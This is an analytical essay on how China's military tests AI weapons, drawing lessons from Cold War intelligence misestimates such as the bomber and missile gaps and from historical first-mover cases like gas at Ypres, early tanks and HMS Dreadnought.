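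For AI, it matters a lot how much testing follows when engineers retrain the network. As a general principle, the standard requires tests to verify design changes, and it has a faster approval procedure for urgent ones. It was written for weapons of every kind, so it does not specify how many pictures or flights are needed to test a retrained network. Chinese authors complained between 2020 and 2022 that the country lacked agreed standards for testing AI weapons, and no public source shows whether the PLA has since adopted any.

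Western militaries have published far more about their testing than the Chinese military has. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists 240 testing practices from 26 documents, most of them American, British or NATO publications. Nobody seems to have compiled a similar list for China. The difference mainly shows how much more open Western militaries are, because publishing a practice doesn't prove that anyone has followed it.

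### Inspection at the factory

Once production starts, officers known as military representatives decide whether to accept each batch. Their rules are in the Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023). They can inspect by themselves, jointly with the builder or through an outside laboratory, but must reach their own verdict. They generally work with the builder on tests that are destructive, long or expensive. If a batch fails twice, they reject it and stop accepting deliveries until the builder has fixed the cause. The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency does similar work in American factories.

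The PLA can also make an exception here and, with approval, finish some of the checks during unit training, after the equipment has left the factory. The military representatives issue the final certificate only after the equipment passes every check, but by then soldiers are already using it.

Factory inspection can catch a loose battery in a drone, but it will rarely catch a blind spot in the drone's neural network, because a drone with the blind spot still matches the approved design. Strict factory inspection therefore can't make up for weak operational testing.

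### A brigade tries out mine-clearing machines

On April 20, 2026, *PLA Daily* published an unusually frank account of a trial of uncrewed mine-clearing equipment. *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes how a deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army stayed late to work through the equipment's faults. The machines had trouble communicating in difficult terrain and coordinating with crewed vehicles.

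The manufacturer had expected a test on flat ground, but the brigade's site had barbed wire, trenches and tetrahedral obstacles. When the test was going badly, a company technician took the commander aside and asked him to "ease up". The newspaper reported the commander's view that testing is "a process of discovering and solving problems" and that lowering the standard could get soldiers killed.

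The editors obviously picked a flattering example, and one brigade doesn't represent the whole army. But they would have little reason to praise an officer for refusing favours to a manufacturer if such favours were unheard of. The article also mentioned people the PLA had punished for having lavish meals with factory staff and overlooking substandard equipment. The Takshashila commentary infers that the PLA has probably fielded equipment that fell short of combat standards. That is plausible, though the newspaper did not admit it.

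It is unclear whether the brigade already had the machines for regular use. If it did, soldiers were discovering faults that the earlier testing stages had missed. If the machines were still on trial, the test was finding faults as intended.

The PLA does expect to learn some things about its weapons after fielding them. *Research on the Design Method of Equipment in Service Assessment Subjects* (Zhou, 2022), a paper from the PLA's Army Academy of Armored Forces, proposed collecting test data during ordinary training, exercises and maintenance to avoid disrupting the units. This resembles the "continuous field experimentation" that Hegseth wants, except that Zhou treats it as the last of several stages.

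Zhou also wanted to limit the number of trials by choosing combinations of conditions efficiently. Testing every combination of four conditions with three settings each, such as terrain, weather, time of day and jamming, takes $3^4 = 81$ trials. An orthogonal design, the kind of plan Zhou recommends, covers every pair of settings from different conditions once in nine trials. But the settings of any three conditions can combine in 27 ways, and the nine trials cover only nine of them. If a fault appears only in snow, at dusk and under heavy jamming, the plan has a two-in-three chance of missing it.

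Testers in other countries also use such designs, and they are sensible for testing an infantry vehicle's brakes. They are riskier for a neural network, which can work in snow, at dusk or under jamming and still fail when all three occur together.

### What the corruption cases show

Bribery can undermine any of these stages. In May 2026 a Chinese court announced verdicts in the bribery cases of two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu. Wei had commanded the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Li was running the Equipment Development Department when it issued the standard on design changes. Gunnell, in *Corruption and PLA Generals*, interprets the announcement as a deliberate warning that the PLA cannot become a world-class force if corruption continues on its current scale.

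A bribery conviction doesn't prove that anybody faked a test, because an official can take a bribe for choosing between two good suppliers. The same caution applies to the arms companies. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025) reports that investigators have pursued senior officials at several of them for corruption and conflicts of interest. These companies include Norinco, which unveiled the DeepSeek-powered vehicle, and both big state aerospace groups.

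Evidence about suppliers bears more directly on weapon quality. About 3,000 private companies were working on military production by 2018, according to the Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Marching on Quicksand*. Researchers in China worried that many lacked the right qualifications and would cut costs by using substandard components. The Equipment Development Department later tightened its entry requirements. Revised regulations on equipment research, which cover quality control and acceptance, took effect in March 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

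American officials have gone further than the Chinese charges. According to Asia Times' *The rot eating at China's war machine* (2025), the Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power noted that several ousted leaders had overseen missile projects, raising doubts about whether the weapons were reliable. Those doubts are an inference from who lost their jobs. News stories about specific defects, such as missiles filled with water instead of fuel, relied on unnamed people describing American intelligence. They may be true, but outsiders can't check them.

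Even if these claims are true, they are better evidence about missile hardware than about AI. If a crooked supplier delivers weak batteries, a unit can find many of them by charging its drones, but it has no similarly easy way to detect faked target-recognition results. None of the published cases involves a faked AI test.

The crackdown could improve or weaken testing. In a PLA Daily interview (2019), Wang Changqin described a system of lifelong accountability for the quality of weapons. An officer who may have to answer for a drone decades later has good reason to ask for more trials before approving it, but also to hide any problems that appear afterward.

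*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) lists arguments for doubting that the PLA is preparing for war, including the belief that a corrupt PLA must be ineffective. Corruption is a reason to doubt Chinese test results, but analysts can't infer from it which weapons fail, because an army can buy bad trucks and still test a favoured drone programme properly.

### Does China test less?

The best-documented weakness is a lack of independence. Under the published standard, the builder has a role in operational tests, which Chinese engineers have criticised in print.

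It is reasonable to infer that China's early-stage tests are less realistic, since many take place in laboratories. The inference is weaker for later stages, because the brigade with the mine-clearing machines and the units at Zhurihe both trained against obstacles or deception. The rules clearly allow some testing after fielding, but nobody outside China knows how often it replaces earlier trials, or how many trials a weapon goes through before approval.

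The only demonstrable weakness in Chinese testing is that it is less independent, which probably doesn't save much time. A trial of 300 flights takes about as long whether or not the scorers are independent of the builder. Running fewer trials would save time, but there is no public evidence that China does so. The claim that China is faster because it tests less is therefore unproven, even for drones, where China may well be ahead. This weakens the argument that America must test less to keep up.

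### Telling light testing from secret testing

Outsiders can detect some kinds of testing. Suppose that a thorough outdoor trial of a drone swarm takes 20 days of flying and a light one takes three, and that American satellites and listening posts have a 10% chance of noticing each day's flights. They would miss the thorough trial with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, and the light one with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%. Seeing no flights would therefore raise the odds that the testing was light about sixfold. This is useful evidence, but an analyst who watched the wrong test range or the wrong month would also see nothing and would draw the same conclusion by mistake.

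This method doesn't work for software that the PLA tests on computers indoors, because the building looks the same in satellite images whether or not engineers are running simulated battles inside. Much of the testing of targeting software could happen this way, so outsiders have little hope of measuring it from a distance. The time between a trial batch and mass production is also a weak clue to how much testing was done, because a short gap could mean either light testing or testing that began early in secret.

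Even if Chinese testing is light, American planners can't count on Chinese weapons failing. Suppose China sends 1,000 drones against a fleet, and each has an independent 20% chance of failing. About 800 arrive. Now suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that a shared fault stops all of them. The average is still 800, but there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 arrive, so the fleet needs a defence against 1,000. Light testing makes such shared faults more likely to go undetected until a war.

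Chinese commanders would be uncertain too. They may hesitate to launch an invasion that depends on the drones if they know how little testing the drones have had. But if the builder has shown them only successful tests on flat ground in good weather, they may be overconfident, which would be worse for everyone.

With the full text of the 2022 regulations, analysts could answer some of the questions about the testers' independence. To judge how testing is done in practice, they would need the test record of at least one fielded AI system, including the number of trials, the conditions, the failures and who decided what counted as a failure. DOT&E publishes annual reports that let outsiders follow some American programmes this closely, and the PLA has no known equivalent. A list of weapons that Chinese testers had rejected or sent back would be especially good evidence of independence, because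 programme offices rarely welcome such decisions.

Existing records may offer some clues about how the PLA tests its weapons. Researchers could search CSET's collection of more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests for decoys, jammers, simulators and evaluation software. Contract notices might then show which of these the PLA bought. Foreign armies that have bought Chinese armed drones also have acceptance tests and crash records. Those would be good evidence about engines and radio links but weaker evidence about AI, since China may export the drones with different software from the PLA's.

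## The bomber gap, the missile gap and other misjudged rivals

Throughout the Cold War, American officials had to guess what weapons a secretive Soviet Union had. Many of their forecasts have since been declassified, so anyone can compare them with what the Soviets turned out to have. Several were badly wrong, some too high and others too low. These mistakes are a fair guide to how much to trust claims that China is ahead.

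### The bomber gap

In 1954 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The following year the Soviet air force flew its new Bison bombers past a reviewing stand in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, what seem to have been the same ten aircraft flew past again in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some of any air force's planes are always out of service, analysts inferred that there might be 40 Bisons, although the ten were probably all that existed.

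By March 1956 the agencies were forecasting 400 Bison and 300 turboprop Bear bombers in service by mid-1959. They admitted that they knew little about Soviet plans, and they based the forecast partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would consider necessary. They warned that they could not "say with confidence" that the bombers would appear.

That summer, American U-2 spy planes made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. Their photographs disproved the US Air Force's claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. But photographs of airfields in 1956 couldn't show how many bombers the factories would build by 1960, and the forecasts came down slowly. In 1957 the agencies still expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. A year later they cut that to between 100 and 200, as the president's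 son, John Eisenhower, noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in their long-range force. The projection analysts made in 1954, before they saw the fly-past, was much closer to these numbers than the one they made afterwards.

In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, and Boeing eventually built 744 B-52 bombers. In January 1961 Eisenhower told Congress that the bomber gap "was always a fiction", according to the blog Weapons and Warfare.

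### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik in October. That December, American agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In February 1960 the agencies lowered the forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers.

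The analysts could estimate the missile's range, accuracy and reliability by monitoring Soviet test launches from outside the country, but they knew far less about how many missiles the Soviets were building. Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimates, described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". His analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed them.

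In April 1960 a working group led by an Army major reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam. The official forecast had changed little by November, when John F. Kennedy won the presidency after campaigning on the missile gap.

Photographs from the new Corona satellites helped to settle the size of the Soviet missile force. By September 1961 the agencies estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, in a report the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that estimate was somewhat high, according to the CIA history.

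A rough calculation shows why photographs mattered so much. By then analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely, and had found five confirmed or possible bases. If there had been 20 bases with eight launchers each, or 160 launchers, in line with the 1960 forecast, and each base had an even chance of lying in the area covered, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 2%. With only a tenth of the area covered, it would have been 99%, so finding few bases was almost no evidence of a small force until analysts had looked at enough of the country.

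The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Soviet leaders probably decided around 1958 to field only a few and wait for a smaller model. Meanwhile, they had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Americans were right that the Soviet Union could field many missiles, but they wrongly expected it to choose ICBMs.

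The table compares some of these forecasts with later estimates. The American agencies' views for 1963 come partly from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last figure comes from a later estimate that the State Department also published.

| What they forecast | When | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, mid-1959 | March 1956 | 700 | Fewer than about 200 |
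| ICBMs, mid-1961 | December 1957 | Up to 500 | 10–25, or fewer |
| ICBMs, mid-1961 | February 1960 | 140–200 | 10–25, or fewer |
| ICBMs, mid-1963 (CIA) | 1960 | 400 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| ICBMs, mid-1963 (Air Force) | 1960 | 700 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| ICBMs, mid-1963 (Air Force) | September 1961 | 250 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| ICBMs, mid-1963 (most agencies) | September 1961 | 75–125 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

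Once analysts could see the launch sites, most of them forecast the next two years well.

In March 1961, six months before the agencies corrected their estimate, Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarine programme and double the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The false alarm can't fully explain this buildup. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had said in February that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

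### The MiG-25

Western analysts also overrated the quality of some Soviet weapons. The MiG-25, a fighter that set speed and altitude records in the 1960s, had large wings and engines. Many in the West concluded that it was an agile, long-range dogfighter, and the US Air Force wanted its new F-15 to be able to beat it.

On September 6, 1976, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 to Hakodate in Japan and defected. American and Japanese specialists took the plane apart and found it was made largely of heavy steel. It was extremely fast in a straight line, but it turned poorly, had a short range, and could ruin its engines at top speed. Its radar was powerful but relied on old-fashioned vacuum tubes. The plane was designed to intercept bombers and was well suited to that.

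The speed was real. The mistake was to assume that an aircraft with one outstanding quality had the others too.

### Why the estimates were too high

The missile analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove that the Soviet Union had deployed no missiles. They were right, but this left them with no evidence that could lower their estimate. They relied instead on what Soviet industry could build and what they thought Soviet leaders should want. The 1956 bomber estimate similarly described forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire" and was likely to acquire. The factories probably could have built 700 bombers, but Soviet leaders cared less about heavy bombers than the Americans expected.

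Analysts could easily make the same error about China, because the capacity of its drone factories doesn't establish how many drones the PLA has ordered.

Soviet leaders also bluffed. They circled the Bisons, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which American analysts took seriously. A country that is behind has a good reason to look stronger than it is, especially if it fears an attack. But a government planning a surprise would rather look weak, so analysts can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate just from knowing that a rival lies.

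Some Americans had an interest in high numbers. In January 1948, long before the fly-past, a presidential commission on air power called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). In 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, expected the Soviets to have 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Army and Navy expected 50. The Air Force's estimate stayed well above the others even after the satellite photographs.

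Interests can't be the whole explanation, though. The Army and Navy did not want the Air Force's budget to grow, yet their estimate was at least twice the figure that every agency except the Air Force accepted in September 1961. Rivalry between the services better explains why the estimates varied than why they were all too high. Likewise, Nicolas Chaillan may have sincerely believed his 2021 claim about China, whatever his commercial interests.

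Outside reviewers don't necessarily correct the bias either. In 1976 the government asked a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess the intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the panel argued that Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first, and its conclusions influenced later official estimates of Soviet intentions.

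High estimates may also help to create the threat they describe. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* says one of the analysts' blind spots was that American reactions to their estimates could change what the Soviets built. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its ICBM force in the second half of the 1960s, after the American build-up, though it had other reasons to do so. If American and Chinese officers each believe their own side is behind, they could each take the other side's efforts to catch up as proof.

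### Estimates that were too low

In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor predicted that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 CIA analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. As Steury (2005) describes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, they repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their first bomb.

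The analysts had relied on how long the American project had taken and on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. They gave too little weight to Soviet spying and to the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

The analysts also had evidence that should have changed their minds. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only known use for such pure calcium in those quantities was making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. Wartime aerial photographs supported the report. But the analysts trusted their figure for uranium reserves and concluded that the programme must be going badly. Steury thinks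 that scientists used to hard data may have undervalued a report from a spy.

Some officials had prepared for the analysts to be wrong. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a way to detect foreign nuclear tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim detection network was running by the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive. It helped the United States learn of the Soviet test within weeks.

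American analysts also underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1960s. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* found that they underestimated by about as many launchers as they had earlier overestimated, though the error was a smaller share of a much larger force. They had not recognised how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress with the actual numbers and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. He used this to argue against the popular belief that Washington always exaggerated Soviet strength and so drove the arms race by itself.

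China's nuclear build-up is a more recent example. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile of warheads in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within ten years. Its 2023 report estimated more than 500. The increase came about three times as fast as the Pentagon's wording suggested, though the forecast was not strictly wrong, because "at least double" was a minimum. Part of the rise may reflect warheads that the Pentagon had missed in 2020. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite pictures found large fields of new missile silos in China's deserts, but they could not count the missiles inside.

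These cases are a reason not to assume that every claim of a Chinese lead is another false alarm like the missile gap. Someone who had learned from the bomber gap to halve every alarming estimate would have badly underestimated rivals in 1965 and again in 2020.

### Which mistake is more common

No study seems to compare the two errors across many rivals and kinds of weapon. A CIA officer once tried to work out how often the agency's estimates were right. He explained in the CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* that he had to give up because there were 1,200 to 1,500 papers, each containing many separate judgments and some with dissenting footnotes.

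The closest thing to a count of these misjudgments covers only Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reprints a secret 1989 CIA review of 17 weapons that analysts had expected to enter service since 1970. The predicted dates were too early for ten weapons, accurate for six and too late for one. If early and late errors were equally likely, a split of ten to one or worse in either direction would happen about 1% of the time. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the same agencies made all the forecasts and arms control treaties delayed several of the weapons.

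In every estimate from 1974 to 1986, the analysts also overestimated how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons. In 1975 they predicted that the Soviets would replace over 90% of their long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60%. The rapid Soviet build-up of the late 1960s had exceeded earlier forecasts, and the analysts then used it as a guide. This helped make their later forecasts too high, because the Soviets never built at that pace again.

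The analysts also erred in the other direction, expecting submarine missiles to carry only about half as many warheads as they actually did. For a while this offset the exaggerated pace of replacement, so their forecast of total warheads was about right.

The 17 weapons are a modest reason to expect a new Chinese system to reach military units later than forecast. Programmes run into technical problems, and foreign analysts know less about those problems than about the plans. These cases are less useful for judging a sudden change of policy, such as Beijing's decision to build hundreds of missile silos.

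### Why software is harder to judge than missiles

The disputes over the bomber and missile gaps ended when Americans could photograph Soviet bombers and missiles. Satellite photographs can show how many Chinese drones are parked outdoors on an airfield, but not whether their software can recognise a warship under jamming. Few photographs would settle a dispute about an "AI gap", so a mistaken belief could last far longer than the four years between Sputnik and the September 1961 estimate.

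A weapon's performance was hard to judge even when analysts could see the weapon. In a 1976 review that Garthoff also reprints, CIA evaluators reported years of disagreement over the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that seemed designed for targets in Europe and Asia but might have been able to reach the United States. They also found that analysts had estimated a submarine missile's range at 3,100 nautical miles, or 3,500 at most, until the Soviets fired one 4,200 nautical miles in 1972.

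Software makes overestimates more likely in one respect, because photographs can't show how well it works. If analysts assume that a drone performs as well in every brigade as it did in a televised demonstration, they will repeat the mistake made about the MiG-25.

But software can also improve without any outward sign. The Soviet Union had to clear forests and pour concrete for months to build another 100 missiles, whereas the PLA may only have to copy a new program to 1,000 drones already in service to improve them. Suppose 300 of those drones could find a ship despite jamming before the update and 800 could afterwards. An analyst who correctly counted 1,000 drones both times would miss the change. Analysts may therefore overrate Chinese systems when they first appear and underrate how quickly they improve later, though nobody has the data to check.

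A captured or exported drone could reveal the weaknesses of a rival's AI, as Belenko's aircraft revealed those of the MiG-25. If engineers could extract the drone's neural network, they could run it on thousands of pictures and learn where it failed. But the MiG-25 that landed in Japan was much like the others in service, whereas a captured drone might have older software than the rest of its fleet.

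Analysts can also tell little from an accurate count of a rival's weapons about how the rival tested them. The Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers in 1961 because its missile was too cumbersome, not because the missile had done badly in tests. A larger force would not have meant that Soviet engineers had tested it less thoroughly. In the September 1961 estimate, the analysts thought it possible that in an emergency the Soviets would deploy their next missile before testing it thoroughly, but added that the Soviets "could not have very much confidence" in such a force.

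They could make that judgment because they had watched nearly every successful Soviet test launch, though they had to guess how many missiles there were. Outsiders can seldom see tests of Chinese military AI, even when they can count the equipment, so the Cold War record offers little guidance on whether Americans judge a rival's testing accurately.

Some people would still rather plan for the worst, since a missed threat could lose a war while a false alarm only wastes money. That was a reasonable argument for buying bombers. The B-52s worked, and the Air Force still flies some of them 70 years later. It is a weaker argument for testing less, because if the military cut tests over a false alarm about China, American units would have weapons whose faults nobody had found. Officials should therefore want better evidence of a Chinese lead before cutting tests than before buying more drones.

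## Whether fielding first brings a lasting advantage

Even if better evidence showed that the PLA would field an AI weapon a year before the United States, cutting American tests to catch up would make sense only if fielding the weapon a year late did more harm than fielding an unreliable one. The National Security Commission on AI expected large first-mover advantages in AI, and Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was the worse risk. Business scholars have looked for such advantages since the 1980s, and armies have several times used new weapons that were not ready.

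### What happened to companies that went first

Business schools once taught that the first company into a market usually won it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. *First Movers Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) also described advantages for latecomers, who can benefit from the pioneer's spending, wait for others to settle technical doubts, enter with newer technology, and exploit the pioneer's reluctance to change.

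In a 2012 chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, the same two professors named four conditions that can make a lead last, and they thought a lead could not last without at least some of them. The pioneer can keep its technology to itself, it can take scarce resources before anyone else, switching is costly for its customers, or its product becomes more useful as more people use it.

Only part of this list applies to armies. An army can keep a weapon secret, at least until using it, and a country can buy up scarce chips or hire the best engineers. But switching costs, which discourage customers from moving to a competitor, don't hold back an enemy. A thousand drones that share what they see may be more useful than a thousand that don't, but the other side can build its own network.

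The figures that Lieberman and Montgomery collected are discouraging for pioneers. Imitators could copy a patented invention for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and they copied 60% of such inventions within four years. The average time before a competitor entered the market for a major new product fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. In a study of 36 kinds of product, 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the companies that became early market leaders. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of that study's labels, such as counting Xerox as a latecomer to copiers.

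Researchers often missed failed pioneers and counted their successors as first movers, which made going first look better than it was. People who argue from military history can easily make the same mistake, since people tend to remember the new weapons that worked.

Makers of chip-printing machines are a closer parallel to military AI. Those that moved early to a new generation of machines did badly when other companies had not yet perfected the masks and chemicals the machines needed. An attack drone similarly needs trained crews, radio links and commanders who know how to use it.

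Pioneers kept their lead longest where technology changed slowly. European phone companies that pioneered second-generation mobile networks lost their advantage when the third generation arrived, and AI is changing faster than phone networks did. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", he told UCLA Anderson Review.

However, a company that launches a product late can usually try again with the next one, while a navy that fields a weapon late may lose a war. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if a war began during that time.

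### Why some weapons spread quickly

Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, wrote a 2010 book on how new ways of fighting spread between armed forces, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, he argued that this depends mainly on how much a new method costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, and most navies bought submarines and missiles to sink them instead. Suicide bombing was cheap, but old, successful groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, partly because it would have required too much change.

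A country can copy an AI model for very little money, so cost alone won't protect an early user's lead for long, but the need to reorganise might. If a drone swarm is useful only after a brigade has changed how it trains and who may order a strike, the first army to make those changes could stay ahead for years, even against a rival with identical drones. This may not favour the United States, because in Horowitz's theory long-established and successful organisations tend to find such changes hardest.

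In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that a lead might last for a different reason: modern weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's best, but China was struggling to match American stealth fighters despite massive espionage. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) took this to mean that the first-mover advantage in weapons may be growing.

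*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019) explains that stolen designs leave out much of what experienced workers know, and that a tiny mistake, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a coding error in the flight software, can destroy an aircraft. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. It has since put Chinese engines into its J-20 stealth fighters, so these problems delayed China but did not stop it.

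Their argument fits jet engines much better than cheap drones. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded. Three years later, Russia and Ukraine began fighting a war in which both came to use enormous numbers of drones. An AI weapon combines both kinds of technology. A spy can copy a neural network's file in minutes, but making the network work with a particular radar, missile and crew takes the slowly acquired, practical knowledge that the Gillis describe. That knowledge comes largely from testing, so an army that tests less gains less of what rivals would find hard to copy.

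In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that countries have pulled ahead economically more by spreading a broadly useful technology, such as electricity or machine tools, through many industries than by being first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Ding was explaining economic growth over decades, so his findings are weaker evidence about a war that might last weeks.

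Kane and Chaudhry apply a similar idea to the Pentagon. They think competition depends on how broadly a military integrates AI, not on who fields the most advanced system first. FPRI agrees that spreading AI through the force is the main problem, but concludes instead that the side which "learns and fields the fastest wins". The two disagree about what prevents that spread, and Kane and Chaudhry are more convincing. Soldiers bypass systems they don't trust, and the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its leading AI projects even though it had given a board the power to waive the rules.

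### Gas at Ypres

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. The weapon was crude, and the Germans had waited weeks for the wind to blow the right way. But the gas opened a gap four miles (6.4 km) wide in the Allied line, according to Britain's National Army Museum.

The German army had almost no troops ready to send through the gap its gas attack had opened in the Allied line. Reid (2021) explains in *Germany Uses Poison Gas Against Allied Troops* that the German chief of staff had ordered the attack as an experiment, and that the reserves meant for it had gone to Russia while it was delayed. Robson, in *War 1915 badly planned disasters*, thinks the attack was also meant to cover the withdrawal of eleven divisions to the east. The Germans advanced about a mile and a half, and by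 the second day Allied soldiers had improvised masks.

The British released their own chlorine at Loos five months later, but it was no more reliable. The wind blew some of the gas back and injured 2,632 British soldiers, though only seven died, according to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*. After that the advantage moved to the Allies, because the prevailing wind on the western front blew towards the German trenches. Reid counts 24 German gas attacks during the war and more than 170 against the Germans. The count must leave out most gas shells, which German guns fired in huge numbers, so it overstates the Allied advantage. According to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, the main powers produced more than 200,000 tons of chemical agents, but gas never decided the war.

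Germany's surprise therefore lasted about a day, and its monopoly on gas lasted five months. More trials of the cylinders would not have helped much, because the gas worked but the army was not prepared to exploit it. Waiting also risked losing the surprise. Two German deserters had already described the plan and shown the French their masks, and the attack was a surprise only because French generals did not believe the warnings.

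### Tanks on the Somme and at Cambrai

The British used tanks for the first time on September 15, 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. They had 49, of which about 32 reached the starting line. Others broke down or got stuck, and many crews had never driven over ground torn up by shells. The attack took the village of Flers and gained a mile or more but did not break the German line. Reid compares this use of a few tanks to the wasted surprise at Ypres, and critics at the time also thought the army should have waited until it had hundreds.

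But the army learned a good deal from the Somme. Within days, its commander, Douglas Haig, asked for 1,000 more tanks. Engineers improved the armour, and officers learned to keep tanks away from heavily shelled ground. At Cambrai on November 20, 1917, the British attacked with 476 tanks, including supply vehicles, over fairly firm ground. The crews carried bundles of brushwood to drop into wide trenches, and the artillery opened fire without the usual ranging shots that warned defenders of an attack. The troops advanced as far as five miles (8 km) on the first day.

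Even then, 179 tanks were out of action by the evening, through breakdowns and ditching as well as German fire. The British again had too few fresh troops to keep going, and ten days later a German counter-attack began to win back much of the ground.

The Germans had known about tanks for 14 months by then. They had widened some trenches and issued more armour-piercing bullets, but they were slow to build their own tanks. They made about 20 and did not use them in battle until March 1918. The early attack on the Somme gave away less than the critics feared because the German army underrated the new weapon.

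Of these cases, this one best supports using a weapon early to learn from it. Some lessons required a battle, such as how German gunners would respond and how infantry and tanks could work together. But the army could have learned on a cratered training ground in England that tanks broke down and got stuck. The army could learn from the Somme only because surviving crews reported what had gone wrong and factories then had a year to act on their reports.

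### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain's Royal Navy built the battleship *Dreadnought* very fast and still tested it. Workers laid the keel in October 1905, and the ship went to sea for its first trials a year and a day later. Planners considered the design so experimental that they decided to hold back orders for similar ships until the trials were finished. *Dreadnought* joined the fleet in December 1906, then went on a cruise of several weeks that revealed faults in the steering and in the cooling of the ammunition stores. Later refits dealt with both.

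*Dreadnought* could fire eight heavy guns to one side, where other battleships could fire four, and its steam turbines could sustain nearly 21 knots. This gave Britain a real but short lead. Germany's first comparable ship, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. The Kaiser had approved a battleship with only big guns as its main armament in March 1905, before the British laid *Dreadnought*'s keel, so Germany had not needed to copy the idea.

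*Dreadnought* also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete. Sandhaus writes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. Horowitz likewise thought *Dreadnought* helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because the Germans had fewer old ships to replace.

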